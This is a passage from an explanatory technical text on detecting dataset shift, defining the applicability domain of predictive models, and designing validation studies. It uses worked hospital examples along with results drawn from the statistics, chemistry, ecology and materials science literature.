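The largest test gives the strongest evidence that a difference exists, but its classifier is barely better than guessing. The smallest test is not significant, but its interval includes a substantial difference as well as no difference. By the power formula in Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a classifier whose true accuracy is 56% would give a significant result about 33% of the time with 100 held-out cases and 98% of the time with 1,000. A non-significant result from a small test is therefore poor evidence that two data sets match. To support a claim of similarity, Hospital B would need an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference exceeds some margin unless the data rule that out.

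The classifier's accuracy also gives a rough measure of how much the datasets differ. On balanced data, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. Doubling the number of points by which a classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% therefore gives a minimum for that distance, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 56% means a distance of at least 12 percentage points, and 51% means at least 2. A rule that assigns everyone under 65 to Hospital A and everyone else to Hospital B is right for 80% of one hospital's patients and 70% of the other's, so its accuracy is 75%, which gives the same 50 points as the comparison of age bands. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses such a measure to compare driving conditions. A better classifier might find more differences, so a low accuracy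 doesn't limit how much the risk model's performance could change.

The analyst can also look at the cases the classifier assigned most confidently and the inputs it relied on. This often exposes trivial clues, such as dates or the number of decimal places a laboratory reports. The analyst should remove clues that the risk model does not use and rerun the test.

### How well the tests detect shifts

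In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class, and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered sets. They also tried several ways to compress each image to a few numbers before testing. The table shows how often four of the combinations detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

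| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used the existing image classifier, which gives ten probabilities, one for each class. The Bonferroni correction therefore covers ten tests instead of one for each of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The classifier two-sample test did badly with few images, partly because it needed half of them for training. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

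Researchers still use the study as a reference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduces the study's KS and MMD results to check its own tests. But results from two sets of small images are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on hospital records, and newer comparisons rank the methods differently.

*An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) tested 36 methods on artificial data with 2 to 50 variables. Pairs of data sets had 50 to 1,000 cases in total. No method was best in every scenario. One using distances between cases came close to the best result in almost 70% of the scenarios, and a combination of four methods did so in 90%. Different methods were best at detecting changes in means, in spread and in correlations. A classifier test using nearest neighbours was among the weakest. However,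 when Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers from five pairs of fields, a classifier test using a neural network detected the difference every time.

Hospital B could reasonably start with one-variable tests, which show directly which inputs changed, and add MMD to look for changes in combinations of inputs. A classifier test is a better fit for images, text or very large data sets. If the hospital runs several tests, the correction for multiple testing should cover all of them.

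### The membership model

Medical statisticians use a similar method to interpret a finished validation study. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) fit a logistic regression, which they call a membership model, to predict whether a patient belongs to the development data or the validation data. Its inputs include the original model's inputs and the outcome, so it requires known outcomes. An AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups of patients are similar, and the study has tested reproducibility, or whether the original model works on new patients of the same kind. A higher AUROC means the study has tested transportability, or whether the original model works on a different mix of patients.

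Their example is a model that detects deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, tested on three outside data sets.

| Data set | Patients | Patients with a clot | Membership model's AUROC | Thrombosis model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2 | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3 | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

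The confidence interval for the first membership AUROC, 0.54 to 0.59, excludes 0.5, so the patients in that study were detectably different from the development patients. Debray and colleagues still treat the two groups as largely the same because the difference is small. The other two studies are better evidence that the model can be used elsewhere. The model ranked patients more accurately in those studies than in the development data because their risks were more spread out.

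A similar mix of patients did not guarantee accurate risk estimates. The model overestimated risk in the first validation study, where a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to a real risk of about 13%, and underestimated it in the third, where the same prediction corresponded to about 32%. Debray and colleagues suggest that such errors can occur when the model lacks important predictors. A membership model with the same inputs could miss those predictors too.

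The method normally requires individual records from both the development and deployment data, which a company may be unable to share. Debray and colleagues explain that an approximate version can use just the means and covariances of the inputs, though these summaries hide subtle differences.

### Detectable differences that do no harm

Suppose a model is always right about patients in groups 1 and 2 and always wrong about those in group 3, at every hospital. Its overall accuracy then differs between hospitals only if the proportion of patients in group 3 differs.

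| | Hospital A | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Group 3 | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Best classifier's accuracy at telling the hospital from A | – | 65% | 51.5% |
| z with 1,000 held-out cases | – | 9.5 | 0.9 |

The test gives overwhelming evidence that Hospital C differs from Hospital A, but the model works equally well at both. The test would usually miss the difference between Hospital A and Hospital D, where the model makes 30% more errors.

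Harmless shifts also occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects from one range of angles as development data and photographs from the opposite range as deployment data. Their tests detected the shift, but the image classifier remained as accurate as before. The tests even found a significant, though also harmless, difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly more to the right in the training set.

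Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. An MMD detector flagged 68% to 100% of the batches in each of the seven harmful shifts. It also flagged every batch in five of the seven harmless shifts, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

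### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Concept shift can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two independent inputs that follow the same normal distribution. At first the outcome is x₁²x₂ plus noise, and later it is x₁x₂² plus noise. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the expected outcome falls from 4 to 2, but a model that learned the old rule would still predict 4. KS tests on 50,000 samples detected no change in the inputs. They also detected no change in the outcomes, because swapping the roles of the two inputs leaves the distribution of outcomes the same.

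To detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, an analyst has to compare the two together. Testing the inputs alone would not reveal the change, even with more patients or a better test. Comparing them together can also be difficult. In scenarios where only this relation changed, Stolte and colleagues found that none of the methods that used the outcomes detected the change well.

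### Tests for harmful shift

Some newer tests are designed to raise an alarm only when performance has probably fallen. Those that use no outcomes from the new setting must rely on an assumption instead.

Detectron, a method from 2023, trains a second model to agree with the deployed model on development cases but disagree with it on deployment cases. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that Detectron raises an alarm if the two models disagree significantly more often than they would on new cases from the development distribution. If the development data determine the right answer, the second model can't easily disagree without also making mistakes on development cases. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the data didn't determine the answer, as with the copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images, though the deployed model might still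 be right. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 cases, and notes that it assumes covariate shift, so it could miss concept shift.

Nguyen and colleagues developed a related test, CALD, for models that can make predictions from a new table of data without retraining. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on some labelled development cases. If the new cases resemble the development cases, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can do both and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm if the error is lower than in 95% of trial runs on development batches.

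With one of the two models tested, CALD detected at least 99% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the seventh. It also raised a false alarm for every batch in two harmless shifts and for 58% of the batches in another. A mathematical guarantee limits false alarms when there is no shift at all, but only if the analyst fixes the settings in advance. In these tests, the researchers chose a setting using known shifted data. They also state that the method does not cover concept shift or pure label shift.

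Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) attributes one such test to Amoukou and colleagues. The test is useful only if the error estimates remain accurate in the new setting, which is hard to check without outcomes.

Getting the correct answers for a few cases from the new setting can replace much of this guesswork. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a classifier to find the cases that differ most from the development data, asking an expert to label them, and checking the model against those labels. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. Because the selected cases are the most unusual, the result can understate the model's accuracy in the new setting as a whole.

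*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of true outcomes with many outcomes estimated by another model. Its test also allows repeated checks after release, and it raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a chosen amount. For Hospital B, the outcome is illness within a year, so true outcomes for new patients would take a year to arrive, but the hospital's older records may already contain enough true outcomes to begin testing.

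## Checking whether a single new case falls inside the tested range

Comparing whole data sets can show that Hospital B's patients differ from Hospital A's, but a nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether to trust the model for that patient. A few patients can resemble nobody in the development data even when the two hospitals have nearly the same patient mix, and many can still be similar when the hospitals are very different. Chemists have worked on this problem for decades and use the term "applicability domain" for the region of input space where tests have shown a model's predictions to be reliable enough for a stated purpose.

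Most checks on a new case measure its distance from the training data. That distance can show that the case is inside the tested range only if someone has measured the model's errors on held-out cases at similar distances.

### A requirement for chemical models

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model estimates a chemical's effects, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that a QSAR model considered by a regulator should come with certain information, including "a defined domain of applicability" (*Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*). The OECD's reason was that these models simplify, so each one gives reliable predictions only for certain chemical structures, properties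 and mechanisms.

Experience then showed that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions for particular chemicals. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore added a check on each prediction. The assessor asks whether the input was correct, whether the chemical fits the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable, and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. Reliability is assessed separately from fit because the prediction for a chemical inside the domain can still be unreliable.

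Many developers do not meet the 2004 principle. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 models of thyroid hormone disruption, about 37% of those it covered. Developers also have no standard method to follow. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a software library that offers 11 methods. Some draw a box or a convex hull around the training data, and the others mostly use leverage, distance or density.

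### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression. If X is the table of training cases, with a column of ones added for the intercept, and x is the new case, then

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

With a single variable, this becomes

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / ((n − 1) × s²)

where n is the number of training cases and s is their standard deviation. Suppose there are 50 training cases with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A new case at 75 has a leverage of 1/50 + 225/4,900, or about 0.07. A new case at 90 has a leverage of 1/50 + 900/4,900, or about 0.20.

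The average leverage of the training cases is (p + 1)/n, where p is the number of variables and n is the number of training cases. Chemists typically set a warning limit at three times this average, and *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* uses that limit to mark chemicals as outside the domain. Here the limit is 3 × 2/50, or 0.12. Values between about 38 and 82 have leverage below it, so the case at 75 passes and the case at 90 does not.

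If the outcomes vary around the true line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at the new case is σ√h, which is 0.26σ at 75 and 0.45σ at 90. Leverage therefore shows how much an error in the slope matters far from the mean, but only if the relation is a straight line. If it bends above 80, the prediction at 90 could be much worse than the leverage suggests. The limit of three times the average leverage is a convention and isn't based on measured errors.

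Leverage cannot detect a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose 25 of the training cases are at 50 and the other 25 are at 70. The mean is still 60 and the standard deviation is still about 10. A new case at 60 has a leverage of 0.02, the lowest possible value, even though the nearest training cases are 10 units away.

### Nearest neighbours and density

Measuring the distance from the new case to the nearest training cases can reveal such a gap. Analysts usually average over the k nearest, so the result does not depend on a single odd case. For molecules, they often measure similarity with the Tanimoto score, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50, and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* averages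 the score over the three most similar training chemicals.

The same distance can be large where training cases are crowded and ordinary where they are sparse. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives each training chemical its own threshold, based on the data around that chemical.

Kernel density estimation takes account of how many training cases are nearby as well as how close they are. It places a small hump over every training case and adds up the humps:

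density(x) = 1/(nw) × sum over training cases of K((x − xᵢ)/w)

The bandwidth w sets the width of the humps, and K sets their shape. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, use K(u) = ¾(1 − u²) when u is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They then convert the density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

d = 1 − (density at the new case) / (highest density at any training case)

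With the two clusters at 50 and 70 and a bandwidth of 5, the measures compare like this:

| New case | Leverage | Distance to nearest training case | Dissimilarity d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 10 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 20 | 1 |

If one training case were moved from 70 to 90, a new case at 90 would have a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, even though the training data would include only one case there. Its d would be 0.96, because the density at 90 would be only 1/25 of the density at 50.

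Density also has weaknesses. It depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 12 instead of 5, the case at 60 in the original example would have a d of 0.39 and might pass. With this kernel, every case with no training case within the bandwidth gets a d of 1, however far away it is. Density is also hard to estimate with many variables, because the training cases are spread thinly.

### The area of applicability in mapping

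Ecologists often measure something at a limited number of sites, such as the number of plant species, and use a model to fill in the rest of a map from climate and terrain. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a way to mark the parts of the map where the model's measured error should still apply. They standardise the input variables, multiply each by its importance in the model, and calculate

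dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training site / average distance between training sites

The distances measure how much environments differ, not how far apart they are on the ground, so a faraway mountain may be closer in environment to a training site than the neighboring valley is.

The cut-off comes from cross-validation. For each training site, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index using only sites from other folds, because the model learned only from those sites when it predicted that one. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. A location with a higher index is less familiar than nearly all the cases used to estimate the error, so it falls outside what they call the area of applicability. A later version of the method sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023).

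Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the right answer everywhere. Inside the area, the real error matched the cross-validation error on average, partly because they had chosen the 95th percentile to produce that match. In one example with outcomes between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the real error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

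An error estimate applies only to the area calculated from the same cross-validation folds. In another simulation, 500 training sites were clustered around 50 locations. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021 and the area was small. When Meyer and Pebesma held out whole clusters, the error rose to 0.039 and the area became considerably larger. The real errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. Quoting the lower estimate for the larger area would have understated the real error by about half.

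The index uses only the nearest training site, so a location near one isolated site scores as well as a location near fifty. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) added a count of the training sites within the cut-off distance.

### Turning density into a label

Schultz and colleagues wanted a rule that would label any new case as in domain or out of domain. Their procedure has five steps:

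1. Hold out part of the data, and fit both the model and the density estimate to the rest.
2. Repeat this with random parts and with whole clusters of similar cases, so that some held-out cases are unlike the training data.
3. Use the held-out cases' known outcomes, or expert knowledge, to decide which of them were truly in domain.
4. Find the cut-off on d that best reproduces those decisions.
5. Accept a new case if its d is below the cut-off.

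Step 3 needs a definition of "in domain", and because there is no standard definition, they tried four. They scored each cut-off by its precision, the share of accepted cases that were truly in domain, and its recall, the share of in-domain cases accepted. Step 4 picks the cut-off with the highest F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last step needs only the new case's inputs.

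| Basis of the definition | A held-out case is in domain if | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | experts consider the material similar to the training data | 0.71 to 1.00 in 6 tests |
| Its own error | the error is smaller than the outcomes' average distance from their mean | 0.65 to 0.95 in 20 tests |
| Its group's error | the typical error among cases with similar d is below the outcomes' standard deviation | 1.00 in 16 of 20 tests, at least 0.76 in the rest |
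| Its group's stated uncertainty | the uncertainties fit the errors better than a naive model's would | 1.00 in 9 of 20 tests, below 0.70 in another 9 |

The 20 tests combined five data sets with four types of model. The data covered the diffusion of impurities through metals, the strength of steel, the embrittlement of steel by radiation, the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, and an artificial problem. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and similar averages of neural networks, of support vector machines, and of linear regressions.

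Errors generally grew with the dissimilarity d, and stated uncertainties became less accurate, so d did contain useful information in these tests. But maximising F1 was a poor way to use it, and the F1 scores make the labels look better than they were. In 7 of the 20 tests based on single errors, recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of in-domain cases in the data, so the chosen cut-off accepted practically every case. For neural networks on the superconductor data, 57% of cases were in domain, and accepting every case gives an F1 of about 0.72.

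The perfect scores for group errors also warrant some caution. Schultz and colleagues sorted the cases into groups by d, then chose the cut-off and scored it on the same groups, which they acknowledge can cause overfitting.

Schultz and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the method fails. When they shuffled the outcomes so that the model had nothing to learn, every group was out of domain and no cut-off could help. When they used uncalibrated uncertainties, every group was out of domain by the uncertainty definition. When the data had no distinct clusters, the held-out cases were too similar to the training cases to show where the model breaks down. They do not attribute these failures to density itself, but the lack of distinct clusters is a practical problem for anyone whose data come from one narrow source. F1 on the diffusion data was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 variables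 than with larger sets of up to 1,000, and they recommend reducing the number of variables first.

### Setting a cut-off from held-out errors

A user can avoid the problem with F1 by deciding what error is tolerable and reading the cut-off from the held-out cases. Suppose the company sorts its 2,000 test patients at Hospital A by their distance from the training data:

| Distance | Patients | Correct predictions | Accuracy in this band | Accuracy if the model accepts this band and all closer ones |
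|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 to 2 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 300 | 246 | 82% | 90.8% |
| Over 3 | 100 | 66 | 66% | 89.6% |

If the hospital wants at least 80% accuracy for every kind of patient, it should set the cut-off at 3. The last column would be a misleading guide, since most patients in that average are familiar ones. It stays near 90% even when the model accepts patients for whom it is wrong a third of the time.

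Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 would prevent 54 wrong predictions but also discard 246 correct ones. The trade-off was much worse for chemical similarity in the diffusion data. At the cut-off with the highest F1, Schultz and colleagues had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. To reach a precision of 0.95, they had to lower the cut-off to 0.45, which reduced recall to 0.20. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* similarly compares domain methods by how much performance improves and how many chemicals remain.

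*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (Meng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off like this in a search for metals with very high or very low work functions. The work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. The cut-off was a d of 0.97, where the typical held-out error reached half the standard deviation of the outcomes. That is twice as strict as the definition Schultz and colleagues used. The rule correctly accepted 84% of cases, correctly rejected 9.4% and wrongly accepted 0.64%. That leaves about 6% wrongly rejected, although the paper's stated total of 95.4% correct would imply about 4%.

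The filter kept about 10.5 million of 11 million candidate surfaces. After further screening, physics calculations confirmed 209 surfaces with very low work functions and 227 with very high ones. However, the rule also put every training surface with a work function above 7 electronvolts out of domain, even though the search was meant to find such extremes. Meng and colleagues report no physics calculations for the rejected surfaces, so the number of good candidates among them is unknown.

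### Extrapolation tests that were mostly interpolation

Researchers can also use a density check to find out whether a test was as hard as its name suggests. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests that looked like extrapolation. In each, they removed one group of materials from the training data, such as all those containing magnesium or all those with a certain crystal symmetry. They then predicted a property of the removed group, mainly formation energy, which indicates how stable a material is.

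Most of the tests were easy. A neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in 85% of the tests that left out one element at a time from the Materials Project database. A much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%.

To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the materials onto two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data around each test case. For magnesium, 76% of the test materials were in well-covered regions. For oxygen, 87% were outside them, and the model's predictions for those were hardly better than guessing the average. Li and colleagues also found that 92% of the test materials with five or more elements were in regions covered by the training data, which came from simpler materials. Earlier researchers had presented good predictions for these test materials as a sign that large models gain new abilities.

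The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data. Where the training data covered the test cases, a larger training set reduced the error. But when Li and colleagues left hydrogen compounds out of the training data from another database, increasing the training set from about 10,000 materials to a million made the error on those compounds five times larger. The additional data had strengthened the model's reliance on patterns that do not hold for hydrogen.

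The magnesium test was easy partly because the models represent each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place magnesium among elements in the training data. A language model that processed each element's symbol as a separate piece of text did well on ordinary tests but was the worst model on most of the tests with a missing element. The same compound can therefore resemble the training data in one model's representation but not in another's.

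These percentages depend on the two-dimensional projection and the density threshold chosen. Even so, a developer should not describe a test as extrapolation just because it leaves out a named category.

### Why distance and error can disagree

The right cut-off between reliable and unreliable predictions depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In Hospital A's table, accuracy falls gradually from 94% to 66%, with no single point at which predictions become unreliable. A hospital might accept 82% accuracy for scheduling a check-up but not for withholding treatment.

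Distance also depends on how the analyst represents the data. Suppose two training sites have annual rainfall of 100 and 1,000 millimetres, and a new location has 400. The drier site is nearer in millimetres, but the wetter one is nearer on a logarithmic scale. Meyer and Pebesma point out that switching to logarithms would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could greatly change its area of applicability.

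With many inputs, an important difference in one of them may barely change the overall distance between patients. Suppose a risk model has 100 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random patients are typically about √200, or 14.1, apart. An otherwise typical patient who is three standard deviations older than average is typically about 14.4 from other patients. No reasonable cut-off would catch that difference. Weighting inputs by importance helps, but if the training data had no patients aged 80 or over, the model could not have learned how much age matters after 80. Hospital B should therefore keep a simple age rule alongside any distance check.

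A model can predict an unusual case well if the relation it learned still holds, and a familiar-looking case badly if something not recorded in its data has changed, such as the introduction of a new medicine. In chemistry, two nearly identical molecules can also have very different effects, which is called an activity cliff. If one of them was in the training data, a distance measure would rate the other as safe to predict.

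Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, show how much familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. They trained a neural network to detect cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital and tested it on images from another. For each new image, they measured

S = average distance to the k nearest training images / √2

S measures how far a new image is from its k nearest training images in the network's internal representation, where images that the network treats alike are close together. It is 0 if the new image coincides with those training images and 1 if it has nothing in common with them. With k = 10, the median S was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, but a tenth of the correct answers scored above 0.21. If the network is right about 900 of 1,000 images, a cut-off at 0.19 would flag about 50 of the 100 errors and at least 90 correct answers,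 so most flags would be false alarms.

The change of hospital barely affected the score. With k = 1,000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 on new images from the training hospital and 0.19 on images from the other hospital, although the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Pizzochero and Ratti's main interest is philosophical. A theory predicts a result in the strong sense if nobody built the theory to fit that result, and they argue that most successful outputs of machine learning models don't meet this standard because the new cases closely resemble the training data. In their experiment, the network failed most often on the least familiar images, where a success would have been most impressive.

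### What to do with a flagged case

The simplest response to a case outside the tested range is to abstain from predicting. Meyer and colleagues leave locations outside the area of applicability blank on their maps. In an example from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a chemical has two predictions, but only one counts because the other is unreliable and out of domain. A developer whose model abstains should report how often it does so and limit the performance claim to the cases it accepts. At Hospital A, a cut-off of 3 would leave 5% of patients without a prediction, and a cut-off of 2 would leave 20%.

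Someone may still have to make a decision about those patients. Referring them to a doctor works if the doctor has information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year and Hospital A's mix of distances would refer 500 of them with a cut-off of 3, or 2,000 with a cut-off of 2. In chemistry, the extra information often comes from experiments. The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* describes weighing model results together with experimental data and expert review.

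The model can also give its prediction with a wider stated uncertainty. The width should come from errors on held-out cases at a similar distance, because a model's own uncertainty estimate can be least accurate far from its training data. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions and their spread stay constant beyond the last training case. Meyer and colleagues fit a curve relating the dissimilarity index to the cross-validation error, then use it to map the expected error at each location. Hospital A could similarly report 66% accuracy for patients at a distance over 3, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 75%. If all 100 of those test patients were at distances between 3 and 4, the hospital would have no measured error for a patient at 6, and the model should abstain or refer that patient to a doctor.

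## Designing a test that matches the deployment conditions

Checks on a model's inputs can show which patients the model hasn't been tested on, but not how well it performs on them. Measuring performance requires running the model on cases with known outcomes, and the choice of cases determines which claims the score can support.

### Five kinds of test

The table lists Hospital B's main options, starting with the strongest.

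| Cases in the test | Claim the result supports | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of Hospital B's own patients | Accuracy at Hospital B in the sampled period | Someone must establish each outcome, and new patients' outcomes take a year to arrive |
| Patients at a similar hospital | Accuracy there, and at Hospital B if the two are alike in the ways that matter | Access to another hospital's records, and evidence that the two are alike |
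| Hospital A's patients from a later period | Accuracy at Hospital A after the development period | A wait for new cases, and no evidence about other hospitals |
| Whole hospitals left out of training | How much accuracy varies between hospitals of the kind in the data | Records from many hospitals |
| A random part of the development data | Accuracy on new patients from the same source and period | Almost free, but the weakest evidence about Hospital B |

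The order depends on the claim. If Hospital A itself wanted to keep using the model, its later patients would be the best match, and a test at a rural hospital would add little.

A random split is a weak test because both halves share any quirks of the data source. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The model's original score had depended heavily on how the hospital handled its patients.

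Testing a model on data from a later period can reveal changes that a random split hides. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, 4.1% of patients died in 2001, and the model predicted 5.6%. By 2011 deaths had fallen to 2.8%, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, so the model went from overestimating deaths by about a third to predicting nearly three times as many as occurred. Its AUROC, which reflects only how the model ranks patients, showed no steady decline over those years, so a later test based on AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

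Researchers with data from several hospitals can test on each hospital in turn, training on the others each time. Medical statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. Like other cross-validation, it describes the learning method more directly than the final model. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of patients in hospital with heart failure, found that the effects of the predictors hardly varied between hospitals or periods, but the baseline risk of death varied substantially. A hospital that adopted such a model could probably trust its ranking of patients, but might have to raise or lower all the predicted risks.

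### Targeted validation

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that researchers should first name the population and setting where they intend a model to be used, then find test data that match. Developers often test on whatever outside data they can get instead. Calling a model "validated" has no meaning unless they also name the population and setting it is valid for.

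One example is T-MACS, which predicts whether a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. That test is suitable for using T-MACS in Manchester, but a London hospital would need its own. Other researchers tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. Their results are very good evidence of how well it would work in an Australian hospital, but little evidence for a British one.

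A distant external data set can therefore be less relevant than the development data. Sperrin and colleagues consider thorough internal validation sufficient when a hospital develops a model for its own patients, using a large data set that represents them. The developers must also repeat every step of model building when they correct for overfitting, and should check performance in different periods and patient groups. Even then, time will pass between the test and the model's use, as it would with a random sample from Hospital B.

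Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, are more sceptical of distant tests, because a poor result may come from differences in the data rather than a fault in the model, and a good result may be luck. They discuss a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. This happened in 43.8% of cases in the German data but only 8.2% in a study from several Asian countries, where researchers had to adjust the score's baseline. Similar rates did not guarantee accurate predictions. The score's predictions were inaccurate for some groups of patients in two European studies with rates of 44% and 50%, but accurate in one with a rate of 28%. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether an outside data set is similar enough.

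### The case for testing in many places

Patients, equipment and definitions differ between hospitals and change over time, so Van Calster and colleagues regard any single external test as a snapshot. They recommend testing promising models in many places to measure how much performance varies.

Tests of a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19 show why the variation matters. Across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, the average AUROC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new group of patients rather than the uncertainty in the average, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could reasonably expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. Testing at more hospitals would make the estimate of the average more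 precise, but the prediction interval would stay wide if hospitals really differ that much.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sperrin and colleagues also want tests in many hospitals if the developer intends to sell to many hospitals, and Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use. They differ mainly over whether to test in places where nobody plans to use the model. A company that doesn't yet know who its customers will be can use varied tests to learn how much its claims should differ between hospitals. Hospital B would gain more from a local test because it needs the model to work for only one population.

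### Separating familiar from unfamiliar patients

If Hospital B tests the model and it performs poorly, the model may be bad even for the patients it was built for, or Hospital B may have many patients unlike those in the development data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by scoring how closely each external patient resembles the development data.

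The researchers use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It rebuilds records less accurately when they are unlike those it was trained on, so the rebuilding error measures how unusual a patient is. The researchers call a patient similar if this error is below the 90th percentile for the development data. A company could share the trained autoencoder with Hospital B without sharing any patient records.

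The researchers applied the method to the five largest hospitals in a Dutch registry of patients who had an aortic valve replaced through a catheter. The hospitals had 10,693 patients, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. Each hospital in turn served as the external site, while the other four supplied data for a model that predicted those deaths. The researchers scored predictions mainly with the Brier score, because the overall score is then just a weighted average:

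overall score = share of similar patients × their score + share of dissimilar patients × their score

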